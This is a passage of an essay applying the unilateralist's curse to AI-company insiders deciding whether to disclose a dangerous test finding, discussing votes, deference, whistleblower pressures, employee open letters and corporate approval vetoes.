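Lentzos would go further and make scientists, funders and publishers prove that their work is not dangerous, instead of weighing its risks against its benefits. Few disclosures by insiders could meet that standard. A company that wanted to train the power-grid model could not meet it either, so applying the standard to insiders would be fair only if their employers had to meet it too.

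An insider can likewise keep consulting institutions until one approves. If an outside evaluator advises the tester against publication and she then listens only to a keen newspaper editor, her decision is as exposed to the unilateralist's curse as it was before she consulted either.

### Holding a vote, or imagining one

When colleagues can communicate, Bostrom et al. suggest that each should promote a majority vote among those able to act, obey the result and encourage others to obey it. A vote in effect follows the middle estimate of the action's value, so a single very high estimate makes no difference. Most people also consider voting fair.

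The hundred employees could hardly hold such a vote openly. A ballot describing the finding would disclose it to anyone who hadn't seen it, and a written poll on whether to breach confidentiality could be used against them in a lawsuit. They could refer to the finding by its test report number and send the ballot only to people on the report's access list, but the poll would then leave out former employees, who can still publish.

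The options on the ballot could decide the result. Suppose the tester prefers publication, then a report to a regulator, then silence. The manager prefers silence, then the regulator, then publication. The engineer prefers the regulator, then silence, then publication. If the ballot offers only publication or silence, silence wins by two votes to one. If it offers the regulator or silence, the regulator wins by the same margin. Whoever drafts the ballot therefore has a good deal of power, and the employees should at least include the milder options.

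A vote also works only if the losers obey it. At V* = −2, a hundred people voting by majority would almost never choose to publish. If five of them intend to follow their own estimates whatever the result, the chance of a harmful release is 11%. Bostrom and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which five nations could each cool the planet and one wants to vote while reserving the right to go ahead anyway. They think there is an argument for excluding that nation from the vote, since only the others are giving up some of their freedom to decide. Exclusion might encourage nations to commit themselves, but it would not stop the fifth nation from acting alone, or an employee who had already copied the record from publishing it.

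For people who cannot communicate, Bostrom and colleagues propose an imaginary vote. The tester should publish only if she judges that most of those able to publish would vote in favour. This is the easiest form of deference for someone with hazardous information, because she doesn't have to tell anyone anything. The result depends on how well she predicts the others' votes. In the earlier example of fifteen people whose evidence is right 75% of the time, perfect predictions would give the same result as a real vote, with harmful details getting out 1.7% of the time. If each person assumed that the others agreed with her, the figure would return to 98.7%.

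Bostrom and colleagues expect the rule of following a predicted vote to help even when people overestimate how many others share their views, as long as those most eager to act realise that they are unusually eager. An insider who has heard three colleagues call publication reckless has some evidence that she is unusually eager to publish. A colleague who stays silent because he would never risk his own job might still be glad to see her publish, and he would count as a vote in favour.

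Bostrom and colleagues do not commit to any one of these rules. They expect the best norm to combine several, depending on which laws exist and how easily people can confer. With the power-grid record, the tester might talk to the few people they know have it and imagine a vote among the rest.

### Who gets a vote

Bostrom and colleagues limit the vote, real or imagined, to people who could take the action. One advantage is that this group is often easy to identify, though less so when former staff also know the secret. They also mention two wider electorates, everyone competent to judge and everyone the action would affect, and leave the choice open.

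A vote among those able to disclose may be skewed, because some people lack the ability to act only because they once decided that the action was a bad idea and never developed the means. A biologist who thinks it wrong to synthesise viruses will not have made one, and so would be left out of a vote on what to do with it. At an AI company the skew could go either way. People who thought the whole enterprise reckless may never have joined, or may have left before the power-grid test, and they would probably have favoured a warning. But the testers who ran the experiment may be more alarmed than anyone else at the company, which would skew the vote towards a warning.

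Limiting the vote to competent people is reasonable for a question like the tester's, which depends on how attackers and grid operators behave. Specialists in industrial control systems know more about that than most of the hundred employees. But somebody has to decide who is competent, and the tester would be tempted to choose experts who agree with her.

The case for including everyone affected is moral. Bostrom and colleagues imagine three people who could take an action. Two of them favour it, but almost all of the millions who would live with the result think it harmful. It seems wrong for two people to outvote millions. The power-grid finding is similar, since a blackout would affect people who have never heard of the model.

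Outsiders can't vote on whether to release a secret without learning it, however, and telling them already discloses it. Bostrom and colleagues suggest a way around this in a footnote to their working paper. The insider imagines that everyone knows the secret, and asks whether a majority of these informed people would want it released in the real world, where it is still unknown. The question has to be about the real world because in the imagined one the secret is already out, so releasing it there would do no harm and people might as well vote for it.

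### Ellsberg and the wider vote

Daniel Ellsberg's case shows that the result of an imagined vote depends on who is included. In 1971 he leaked the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of American policy in Vietnam that revealed how hopeless the military situation was. Many other officials had the clearance to read it, and Bostrom and colleagues presume that most of them did not think a leak would serve the common good. Deferring to an imagined vote among those officials would have required Ellsberg to keep quiet. Bostrom and colleagues call this implication "unpalatable" in the working paper.

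They give a broader reason to worry there, because conformity helps groups that are already powerful to act together. Their example is a criminal cartel that any one of its mafia bosses could destroy by withdrawing. Society is better off if each boss leaves as soon as it suits him, whatever his partners think. If the bosses believed they were serving the common good, the principle of conformity would help to hold the cartel together. Deference among officials who keep a failing war from the public has a similar effect.

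Bostrom and colleagues respond by counting more people as voters. The American public and opponents of the war abroad had no access to the Pentagon Papers, and many of them would have voted for the leak. Ellsberg would then have been conforming to this larger group, even though he defied the smaller group that had access.

If an insider can choose whose votes count, she can justify any leak by naming some public that would approve. The editors who published the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb presumably thought they had readers on their side. She can largely avoid this problem by settling on the electorate before she considers the answer. Suppose she always asks what everyone affected would want if they understood the facts. Ellsberg's leak would probably pass this test. A general warning about the power grid might pass too, but the exploit details would almost certainly fail, because an informed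 public that depended on the grid would hardly vote to give attackers a list of its weaknesses.

The more serious difficulty is that nobody holds the wider vote. Each insider predicts the result for herself, and the one who most overestimates the public's approval publishes. The curse then affects predictions of the vote instead of estimates of the disclosure's value. If a hundred employees predict the vote no better than they judge V* itself, widening it does nothing to reduce the curse. Ellsberg was better placed than most because opposition to the war was loud and public by 1971, so he did not have to rely on his own enthusiasm as evidence of it. An insider has no such evidence if nobody outside has thought about her secret.

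The wider vote therefore answers the objection that the principle protects officials against the public, but it also removes most of the principle's power to restrain a mistaken individual. An insider who relies on the wider vote should want some sign, other than her own feelings, that the people affected would agree with her.

### A public reading of colleagues' views

Evidence about what colleagues think is just as scarce, but AI insiders produced some in July 2026. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short public statement, employees of competing AI companies warn that AI systems that automate AI research could improve faster than people can understand or control them. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace that work. The statement had 1,134 signatories on its first day, 28 July, according to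 SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and 1,324 by 2 August, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026).

Anthropic's Dario Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI unit. Tyler Johnston, who runs a group that monitors AI companies, told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that such strong agreement among bitter rivals was a warning worth heeding. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed to help establish "common knowledge" that coordination might become necessary, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. This bears directly on the problem of predicting colleagues, because a worried engineer who could previously have believed she was the odd one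 out could, after July, look up the names of those who had signed.

The numbers are harder to interpret. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a newsletter post by Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), reprints a tally by Andrew Trask that compares the number of signatures with staff numbers from LinkedIn. The signatories made up 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's AI staff, or about 4% overall. Mowshowitz points out that the share was much higher among prominent researchers. The other 96% did not vote against the statement. Some may have disagreed with it, but others may never have seen it or may have preferred not to put their names to it. *Pacing the Frontier*, a copy of the first day's list made by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), counts 867 named and 267 anonymous signatories, so nearly a quarter withheld their names from a request that the head of Anthropic had signed.

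The signatories also agreed on less than readers might assume from the length of the list. The text calls for the means to carry out a slowdown, not for a slowdown now. Micah Carroll of OpenAI thought the world might urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban, while a colleague who posts as viemccoy signed and said he was "not in favor of stopping". Mowshowitz thinks the drafters left phrases such as "emerging risks" ambiguous on purpose, so that people with very different fears could sign, and he approves. The ambiguity was probably good politics, but it makes the list a poor guide to what any one signatory would support.

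Above all, it doesn't show how they would vote on a disclosure. Signing revealed no confidential fact and committed nobody to obey a majority. It also answered a different question, since an engineer can want governments to have brakes and still think that leaking a test record is dangerous. The first day's list, for example, included Amodei; Jacob Coxon, who left his company six weeks later with a public warning; Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety; and Jasmine Wang, whom OpenAI later fired over alleged sharing of confidential information. If the tester at the power-grid company found ninety of her colleagues on such a list, she would know that they took the danger seriously, but she could not count on any of them to vote for publication.

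The statement suggests that insiders could vote without disclosing anything by voting on a policy before anyone has a secret to protect. The hundred employees could not circulate a question about this model and the grid, but long before the test they could have asked one another in public whether a company that discovers such a capability should tell the operators within a fixed number of days. The result would not have been binding, but the tester would now know more about what her colleagues would approve.

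### Why obey a vote one thinks is mistaken

Deferring to colleagues in what one does is demanding when the stakes are high. The tester may believe that an attack is coming but lose the vote and have to refrain from acting. Bostrom and colleagues say that their norms do not depend on any one moral theory, but what the tester owes her colleagues varies with the theory she holds.

Rule consequentialists hold that an act is right if it follows the rules whose general acceptance could be expected to have the best consequences. Bostrom and colleagues think it plausible that these rules would include a norm of deference, because the curse does real damage and few people can correct for it in their heads. On this view, the tester acts wrongly if she publishes in defiance of such a norm, even if grid operators later thank her.

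Others can treat the norms as guidelines. They hold that a person has moral reason to act if, and only if, the action would serve the common good, and that deferring usually helps her identify such actions. On this view, breaking a norm is not wrong in itself. The tester could set the norm aside if she had unusually strong grounds to trust her own judgment over the group's, perhaps because she knew that most of the voters had read an inaccurate summary.

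Bostrom and colleagues see a parallel with the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's account of authority. Raz held that one person normally has authority over another if the second would better follow the reasons that already apply to her by obeying the first than by judging for herself. The tester can check whether each body that expects her to defer meets this condition. A security team may well be better than she is at judging how far an exploit could spread, but no better at judging whether the public should know that managers ignored a warning.

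The difference between the two readings matters when other people don't comply. If the other ninety-nine all act on their own estimates, the tester's restraint lowers the chance of a harmful release at V* = −2 only from 90.0% to 89.8%, so deference as a guideline has almost no point. A rule consequentialist has more reason to keep deferring, because she judges a rule by what would happen if people generally accepted it, though she may doubt that her own restraint achieves much.

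Neither reading will satisfy someone who thinks people in danger have a right to a warning, whatever the effect on the common good. On that view, the employees would be voting on something other people are entitled to, and even a large majority could not settle the matter.

Fairness is another reason to comply with a vote. Bostrom and colleagues raise it when they discuss the nation that wants a vote without being bound by the result. People who submit to a vote give up some of their freedom to decide on the understanding that the others will too. A tester who voted, lost and published anyway would be taking advantage of colleagues who kept to that agreement. This reason doesn't apply when she has only imagined how other people would vote, because she has made no agreement with them.

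## Pressures toward silence and the case for acting alone

When the tester defers to her colleagues, she assumes that some of them overrate disclosure and others underrate it, so their mistakes roughly cancel out. But nearly all employees of an AI company may underrate it, because disclosure threatens their jobs and the value of their shares. A vote would then repeat the mistake, and the tester would do better to ignore the vote. Bostrom and colleagues partly concede this, writing that if a group already leans against acting alone, following the principle of conformity makes the bias worse. They claim only that the principle holds unless something outweighs it.

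### Dissenters who proved right

In response to an objection from history, Bostrom and colleagues concede that it is "not at all clear" that the world would be better off if everyone had always followed their principle. Much of what people now regard as progress began with mavericks and dissidents whose contemporaries disapproved and whose institutions tried to stop them. The 2013 working paper discussed Galileo, who on one reading of the principle should have obeyed the Catholic Church and dropped the theory that the Earth orbits the Sun. The published article uses Ellsberg as its example instead.

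Critics of the principle have a longer list of people who did good by acting alone. It includes Ignaz Semmelweis, the Hungarian doctor who made his staff wash their hands when most of the profession saw no need; Harriet Tubman, who led enslaved people to freedom; and Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who decided in 1983 that a warning of American missiles was a false alarm. These critics think that acting alone has mostly done good, and that a general rule of deference would further discourage people who already copy those around them, stay loyal to friends and fear lawsuits or the loss of funding. Where caution is necessary, as with weapons technology, the critics expect people to know the dangers already, so they think well-meaning individuals cause little of the harm.

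Some of these cases don't test the principle. Tubman and the slaveholders she defied had different goals, so they weren't just disagreeing about the facts. Petrov had to decide within minutes, and he wasn't one of several equally informed officers who could each have made the decision. Semmelweis fits better, since other doctors also wanted their patients to live and most of them were wrong about handwashing. But a hospital could try handwashing on one ward and stop if it failed, which nobody can do with a published list of exploits. The critics also seem too confident about weapons, since the staff of *The Progressive* knew the danger and published anyway.

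Bostrom and colleagues suspect that people remember lone initiatives better when they turned out well, perhaps because the successes were rarer but more extreme than the failures. This would explain why dissenters seem to have a good historical record, but it doesn't show that dissent did harm overall. Suppose one lone initiative in ten brings a gain of 20 units and each of the other nine brings a loss of one unit. The ten together still produce a net gain of 11 units, even though most of them failed.

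Their other reply is stronger. Even if acting alone has done more good than harm, the curse may be real and worth correcting today. Past scholars were probably far too deferential to authority, so a tendency to act too often could have brought them closer to the right amount of independence. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that since the Enlightenment, scientists have come to admire independence and win prizes for originality, so this deference may have weakened or disappeared. If it has, the curse now does more damage in science than it used to.

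Whether this applies to AI insiders depends on where they work. An employee who publishes her company's test results may lose her job, so her position is in some ways closer to that of the deferential scholars than to that of modern scientists, who may win prizes for publishing surprising results.

### When everyone leans the same way

Suppose warning grid operators would do good (V* = +1), but pressure inside the company lowers every employee's estimate by two units. The estimates then centre on −1, and each employee has a 15.9% chance of favouring the warning. If five employees can issue it and all obey a majority vote, the warning gets out 3.1% of the time. If any of them may issue it alone, it gets out 57.8% of the time.

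These are the same figures as for a harmful disclosure with V* = −1 and no bias, but there the vote nearly always prevents a mistake, and here it nearly always causes one.

The tester can't tell the two cases apart by asking for more opinions. Suppose four of the five employees oppose disclosure. That result is equally likely whether disclosure is harmful and they judged it fairly, or disclosure is good and they all underrated it by two units. If she thought the first explanation was three times as likely as the second before she asked, she should still think so afterwards. Only evidence about the bias can help her choose between them.

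| Shared bias against disclosure | Good disclosure (V* = +1) released if anyone may act | Good disclosure released by majority vote | Harmful disclosure (V* = −1) released if anyone may act | Harmful disclosure released by majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 96.9% | 57.8% | 3.1% |
| One unit | 96.9% | 50% | 10.9% | 0.01% |
| Two units | 57.8% | 3.1% | 0.7% | almost never |

If good and harmful disclosures of this size are equally common, the vote makes fewer mistakes as long as the shared bias is below about 0.6 units, which is only a bit more than half the size of a typical error. With a stronger bias, the five people make fewer mistakes if each acts on her own estimate.

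Only a much stronger bias justifies acting alone in a larger group. The best threshold for a hundred unbiased employees was an estimate of 2.49. If pressure lowers all their estimates by 2.49 units, they will in effect already be applying that threshold, and discounting further would make them too cautious. If it lowers their estimates by only one unit, they should each still discount by about 1.5.

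This allowance applies only to an insider who feels the same pressure as everyone else. Suppose the tester has left the company, sold her shares and now judges without bias, while pressure holds back her ninety-nine former colleagues by 2.49 units. They keep quiet about as often as careful people would, so their silence is just as informative, and she should still apply the full discount.

Bostrom and colleagues add that a majority vote reduces bias only if people's biases are at least partly independent. Suppose twenty of the hundred employees underrate a disclosure by two units because they own many shares, and the other eighty are unbiased. A majority would still approve a disclosure with V* = +1 almost every time.

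If pressure keeps staff quiet without changing what they believe, a secret ballot would reveal their opinions. But if they have talked themselves into thinking that the company has everything under control, the ballot will be just as biased.

### Shares, and who is left to vote

AI companies often pay staff partly in shares that vest, or become fully theirs, only after some time at the company. An employee who speaks out and is dismissed may lose any unvested shares, as Coxon did when he resigned.

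Under OpenAI's old exit agreements, people who left could lose even vested shares. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance and forecasting at the company, resigned in 2024 and refused to sign one. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a Berlin nonprofit that supports AI insiders with concerns, reports in *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo* that he risked about 85% of his family's net worth, which news outlets estimated at $1.7 million to $2 million.

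The agreements also forbade signers to mention that the agreements existed. AIWI cites an estimate that more than 500 people may have signed. Their silence showed very little about whether they had complaints, because they had promised not to speak, but an employee who did not know about the promise might reasonably have thought they had none. Kokotajlo could tell the public about the terms because he had not accepted them.

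It is harder to show that shares change what people believe. An engineer whose family's savings depend on her employer has a reason to hope that the safeguards will work. Most of her colleagues have the same reason, so a vote would not remove any resulting bias. But nobody seems to have measured the effect among AI staff. Marks's remark that senior staff at Anthropic tend to be more worried points the other way, since they probably have more money at stake. If he is right, owning shares does not stop people from recognising danger, although it may affect what they think should be done about it.

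The balance of opinion among staff could shift because some people leave, even if no one changed her mind. Suppose a disclosure has V* = +0.5, so that about 69 of a hundred employees favour it and 31 don't. If six in ten of those in favour have resigned over the company's conduct before a vote, the remaining staff will oppose the disclosure by 31 to 28, though none of them has been dishonest or afraid.

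Departures don't remove every dissenter, however. Of the seven people who signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* by name in 2024, Neel Nanda still leads a research team at Google DeepMind. William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler, who had both left OpenAI, now work at Anthropic. Some people also join AI companies because they are worried, hoping to make the work safer from inside. They may stay quiet in public because they think a reputation for embarrassing the company would reduce their influence with its managers. Their silence doesn't necessarily mean they think the public has nothing to fear.

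### Fear of dismissal

The hundred employees of the power-grid company would also remember what happened to people who spoke up elsewhere. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch et al., 2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers two days after its president signed a White House accord. The accord included a commitment to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator. Balesni says he was told that the company no longer trusted him because he talked too much to outside safety organisations. Wang says she accidentally opened an executive's email, which a fault in OpenAI's systems had left available to her, and reported it within minutes. OpenAI maintains that the three mishandled sensitive information.

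OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) argues that almost nobody can prove retaliation in such a case, and that the remaining staff will draw their own conclusions.

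Koch founded AIWI and helped write both articles, so they are not independent assessments. But employees can become more careful without knowing who was right. Someone deciding whether to call an outside evaluator may think Balesni's dismissal was probably justified and still decide not to take the risk.

Insiders can face consequences even for raising concerns internally. Nathan Labenz, who presents the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, helped to test GPT-4 for OpenAI before its release and thought the safety measures were ineffective. He recalls in the podcast's *The AI Whistleblower Initiative* that he took his concerns to the board and was then dropped from the testing programme.

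A larger survey of AI workers suggests that this sort of caution is common. Mousicos (2026), in *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings*, reports that 82% of respondents had at some time kept quiet in an internal meeting about a safety, capability or accuracy concern because speaking up felt professionally risky. More than half had done so more than once. Asked why, 42% mentioned fear of being blacklisted in the industry and 40% fear of losing equity. The survey came from Movchan Agency, and an agency's poll is weak evidence about staff at a handful of leading companies. People who had kept quiet may also have been more willing to respond. The 82% figure does not measure the share of concerns that went unspoken.

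Still, the result fits the many anonymous signatures on *Pacing the Frontier*. If people hide their names on a letter that their bosses have signed, they would probably be much more nervous about a leak that their bosses would oppose. The tester should therefore be wary of judging opinion by what people say in meetings.

### Not knowing how to report

Some insiders keep quiet because they don't know where to take a concern. AIWI surveyed employees of leading AI companies anonymously, mostly through links it passed to people in its network. Karl Koch told The Cognitive Revolution that 55% of respondents did not know about the whistleblowing policy their company claimed to have. More than 90% could not name an organisation that supports whistleblowers. None was confident that the government would understand a concern or act on it.

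Koch didn't say how many people had answered, and an organisation that helps whistleblowers may tend to reach people unhappy with their employers. AIWI later began a second survey, designed with Coventry University, that includes questions only a real insider could answer, so it can discard responses from anyone else.

Employees may also be afraid to find out how internal reporting works. One respondent told AIWI that asking about the procedures felt uncomfortable, and another expected that using official channels would lead to "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal. AIWI's *AI Companies* also cites a former insider who said that managers would automatically learn if someone had attended training on internal reporting. At the start of 2026, OpenAI was still the only major AI company that had published its full whistleblowing policy. When AIWI campaigned for the others to publish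 theirs, one company sent it a cease-and-desist letter, according to The Information.

This kind of ignorance doesn't always lead to silence. Some of AIWI's respondents thought their only option if something important happened was to go straight to a journalist. An employee of the power-grid company who had never heard of a confidential route to the board might therefore choose between saying nothing and leaking the test record, although either could be worse than an internal report. Workplace research by Dungan, Young and Waytz linked whistleblowers' choice between internal and external routes to how fair they thought their organisation was. Chicago Booth's *Whistle-Blowers Act out of a Sense of Morality* adds that the choice was also linked to how well the organisation had taught staff about reporting and their rights.

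About half of AIWI's respondents had little confidence in their ability to judge whether a risk was serious. One worried about turning a minor problem into a major crisis. This looks more like the humility that Bostrom and colleagues recommend than a bias, so many insiders may already be discounting their own judgment. If the tester has lowered her estimate because she doesn't trust herself, she should not lower it again by the full amount for a group of a hundred.

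### What staff tell outside reviewers

An outside reviewer can question employees in private, but this may not free them from these pressures. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, warn that employees may withhold or alter what they tell outsiders who check whether AI companies keep their own safety rules.

Some employees fear retaliation from managers or colleagues, and others expect that nothing would change. Many want to protect their pay. Staff may also share an interest in a good result, because the whole company gains when it releases a model or its market value rises. Homewood and colleagues cite a study in which employees were willing to act dishonestly as a group when they shared the reward. The law can also discourage candour. An employee may worry about breaching her confidentiality agreement, and if a review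 shows that the company knew about a danger and did nothing, a court could treat this as evidence of negligence.

Homewood and colleagues base this mostly on research into auditing and compliance in other industries, so their evidence shows what might happen at AI companies but not how often. However, some evidence from the same field shows that employees sometimes tell reviewers about problems they had not shared with senior management.

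If the power-grid company had let in a reviewer and she had found nothing alarming, the tester would need to know whether the people who ran the test had spoken freely to the reviewer. A reviewer who interviewed only managers, or interviewed staff with a company lawyer in the room, would have learned less than her report might suggest. The tester may be unable to find out how freely they spoke, but she should not count the report as an independent opinion if it rests on what her colleagues were willing to say.

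### Leaving it to somebody else

Besides facing pressure from the company, insiders may keep quiet simply because they know somebody else could speak, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. *Whistleblowing and diffusion of responsibility* (Choo, Grimm and colleagues, 2019) tested this in the laboratory with a version of the ultimatum game, in which one player offers to share a pot of money and the others can accept or reject it.

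Only the player making the offer and one or two of the others, the insiders, knew how much money was in the pot. An insider could pay a small cost to blow the whistle and tell the rest, the outsiders, how much there was. If the pot was small, an insider had a selfish reason to do this, because outsiders might otherwise reject a fair offer that looked stingy. If the pot was large, only concern for the outsiders could explain blowing the whistle.

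When an insider was the only person who could reveal the truth, close to 60% did so, whatever the size of the pot. When a second insider could also reveal it, the share fell to 20% if the pot was large. It did not fall if the pot was small, even though each insider could have saved the cost by leaving disclosure to the other. An earlier version of the study, *Whistleblowing and Diffusion of Responsibility* (Grimm, Choo and colleagues, 2016), concluded that purely altruistic behaviour is fragile.

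If two insiders each speak 20% of the time and decide independently, the chance that at least one speaks is 36%. A lone insider in the experiment spoke about 60% of the time, so adding a second insider made disclosure less likely, the opposite of the unilateralist's curse. The curse could still apply in a larger group, because many small chances add up. A hundred insiders would be less likely to disclose than the lone insider only if each spoke less than about 0.9% of the time.

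Real rates could be that low. Koch estimates that a few thousand people worldwide are well placed to notice the most serious problems at AI companies. As of 2026, AIWI had documented 6 named and 16 anonymous cases of AI insiders who raised concerns. But nobody knows how many of those thousands had anything worth disclosing, so we can't tell from these figures how willing they were to disclose it.

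The experiment also differs from the tester's situation because the insiders knew exactly how much money was in the pot, so they had no reason to disagree about the facts. They differed only in how much they would give up for other people. Diffusion of responsibility therefore makes silence a poor guide to what people think, but it doesn't bias their opinions. If the tester asked the other ninety-nine in a secret ballot whether the grid operators should be warned, people who had been leaving it to somebody else could vote yes.

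Diffusion of responsibility also counteracts people's dislike of being solely responsible for a bad outcome, which Joshua Lewis and colleagues found in their experiments. An insider who believes that only she knows the secret may feel most strongly both that she ought to speak and that she would be to blame if speaking went wrong. If a hundred people know it, she may feel both less strongly.

### Pressures to speak

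Other pressures push insiders towards disclosure. An insider who speaks out may become famous, as Coxon did, and admirers may treat her as a hero. After Kokotajlo's refusal became known, a contributor to the online forum LessWrong described him as "a bit of a heroic figure on Twitter". Kokotajlo had written beforehand that he was a little scared of media attention, so he probably wasn't seeking it, but later insiders can see how people treated him.

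Speaking out has not always damaged people's careers either. Kokotajlo now runs the AI Futures Project, and Jacob Hilton, another of the 2024 signatories, heads the Alignment Research Center. Both signed by name, however, and nothing is known of how the six anonymous signatories have fared. Some insiders could also be paid for reporting, because the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, gives some whistleblowers a share of the penalties that result from their information.

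Friends and allies can also expect an insider to speak out. Many people who work on AI safety belong to a community that takes the risk of human extinction seriously. Some of its members argue that anyone inside an AI company who would prefer the race to stop has a duty to say so publicly, and they want the community to praise those who do and distrust the motives of those who don't. An engineer whose closest friends think this way could lose their respect by keeping quiet, just as she could lose her manager's by speaking. People who joined the industry because they feared catastrophe may also read an ambiguous test result as a sign of the catastrophe they expected.

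An employee with a grievance, such as being passed over for promotion or seeing the company dismiss a friend, may find it easier to believe that the public needs to know what managers are hiding. She may sincerely think she is acting for the common good.

The evidence suggests that most AI insiders lean towards silence when disclosure means revealing confidential facts under their own names, but much less so on policy questions, such as whether governments should slow AI development. Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have joined public campaigns to influence regulation, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Facing Pressure From Within* (2026). The backers of *Pacing the Frontier* included vice presidents at Meta and Google, according to WFTV's *Tech industry workers urge U.S. government to slow pace of A.I. development* (2026).

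Anonymity removes most of the pressure to stay silent, because an employee who passes a reporter the test record without giving her name has less reason to fear for her job or her shares. AIWI found that over twelve months, anonymous reports through journalists had far outpaced named disclosures. The argument that insiders are too timid is therefore strongest for a named report to a regulator or the board, and weakest for an anonymous leak, which is harder to correct if it proves mistaken.

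A general lean towards silence also offers little protection against one person who leans the other way. Suppose the harm from publishing the power-grid record is V* = −2, and pressure lowers the estimates of ninety-nine employees by another two units. The chance that at least one of them publishes it is about 0.3%. If the hundredth has a grievance that raises her estimate by two units, the chance that she publishes it is 50%. Her colleagues would easily outvote her, but their caution can't stop her if everyone may act alone.

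The tester cannot decide whether to publish just by noting that her colleagues have reasons to keep quiet, because almost every insider could say the same, including one who is about to make a serious mistake. She needs to find people who know what her colleagues know but are under less pressure to stay silent. Former employees who took part in the tests and no longer own shares are the obvious candidates, though many may have left because they were alarmed. If they think publishing the record would do more harm than good, she can hardly blame their opposition on money or fear. If they favour publication, she learns less, because people who left in alarm might be expected to favour it.

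## When the employer decides what is too dangerous to say

Former colleagues may give the tester franker advice than current ones, but her employer still sets the rules on disclosure. The company wrote her confidentiality agreement and decides which findings count as sensitive and who may discuss them with outsiders. An AI insider who defers to an existing convention is usually following company policy, and so letting the company decide.

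### One refusal is enough

Suppose the tester follows the policy exactly. She drafts a short warning to grid operators, leaves out the exploit details and asks the company to send it. Five offices have to approve it: safety, security, legal, communications and the chief executive's. The warning would do good (V* = +1), and each office judges it without bias, making errors of the usual size.

Each office wrongly refuses a good warning 15.9% of the time. The warning goes out only if all five approve, which happens about 42% of the time (0.841 to the fifth power). The company therefore blocks a good warning 57.8% of the time, even though every office is fair.

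This is the veto version of the curse. In a note to the 2013 working paper, Bostrom and colleagues give the probability of a wrong refusal, when V* is above zero, as

P = 1 − (1 − F(−V*))^N

Here F(−V*) is the chance that one person's error is large enough to make a good action look bad. Because any one office can refuse, the least favourable estimate decides the outcome. The result for five offices equals the chance that at least one of five people publishes a harmful disclosure with V* = −1, because the two cases are mirror images.

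Bostrom and colleagues mention treaties that take effect only if every signatory ratifies them. They also retell a Norse myth in which Hel, the goddess of the underworld, promises to release the god Baldr if everything in the world weeps for him. Everything weeps except one giantess, so Baldr remains in the underworld.

| Offices that must approve | Good warning blocked (V* = +1) | Very good warning blocked (V* = +2) | Harmful warning approved (V* = −1) |
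|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 2.3% | 15.9% |
| 3 | 40.4% | 6.7% | 0.4% |
| 5 | 57.8% | 10.9% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 82% | 21% | almost never |

Companies add approval steps because of what the last column shows. Five vetoes may be justified for the full test record, since nobody could undo its release. They are much harder to justify for a warning without exploit details, but a company may well send both through the same review.

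Each office could correct for the problem as the three heads of safety could, by assuming that all the others have already approved. Under the earlier assumptions about how often disclosures are good, an office should then refuse only if its estimate is below about −1.13. The company would block the good warning 8% of the time and let a harmful one through 5% of the time. Few officials are likely to reason this way, because people may blame a lawyer for a warning that leads to a lawsuit but will rarely blame her for one the company never sent.

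The tester also has to decide how much a refusal should change her mind. Suppose she at first thinks the warning is equally likely to do good or harm. If she hears only that the company said no, her estimate that it would do good should fall from 50% to about 37%. The drop is modest because any of the five offices can veto a warning, so many good ones are refused. If she hears that four offices approved and one refused, her estimate should rise to more than 99%, since a harmful warning would almost never have persuaded four of them. A company that announces only the final decision therefore withholds most of the information in its offices' opinions. If all five relied on the same briefing, the four approvals would be much weaker evidence.

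A veto doesn't always prevent the action, either. When a permanent member of the United Nations Security Council vetoes a resolution, other countries can sometimes act anyway. Likewise, the five offices can stop only the official warning, and any of the hundred employees could still send her own, probably with less care. A company that refuses too many good warnings may push some of its staff to send warnings that nobody has reviewed, though its confidentiality agreement is meant to prevent those as well.

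### What a hazard label can hide

The people in a real office also have interests of their own. A warning about the power-grid model might embarrass the executives who approved the project, show competitors what the company can do, or give a court evidence that managers knew of the danger. None of these outcomes harms the public, but each gives somebody in the company a motive to conclude, perhaps sincerely, that the information is too dangerous to release.

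If each of five offices can veto a warning, bias in one office can be enough to block it. Suppose four offices judge fairly, but the legal office fears a lawsuit and underrates a good warning by two units. The company then blocks the warning 92% of the time. If the offices decided by majority vote, the same bias would raise the chance of blocking it only from 3.1% to about 10%.

Some critics suspect that people cite the unilateralist's curse to justify censorship when they want to protect some group's power. They point out that the argument applies equally to an author who publishes against everyone's advice and to a reviewer who blocks publication against everyone's advice, because both act alone. Blocking publication this way resembles a heckler's veto, in which someone silences a speaker by objecting loudly enough or by invoking rules against offensive speech.

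An unexplained refusal can be justified, however, because an expert may see a danger that other people miss and be unable to explain it without teaching them how to cause it. The tester could therefore get the same unexplained refusal from a security team that has found a real hazard and from an executive who wants to avoid bad press.

She can learn something by changing the proposal and asking again, because different reasons for refusing respond differently.

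| Reason for refusing | If she removes the exploit details | If only a regulator receives the warning | Once grid operators have made repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers could use it | Much weaker | Much weaker | Mostly gone |
| Competitors could learn from it | Weaker | Weaker | Much the same |
| It would embarrass executives | Much the same | Somewhat weaker | Somewhat weaker |
| A court could treat it as evidence | Much the same | Possibly stronger | Much the same |

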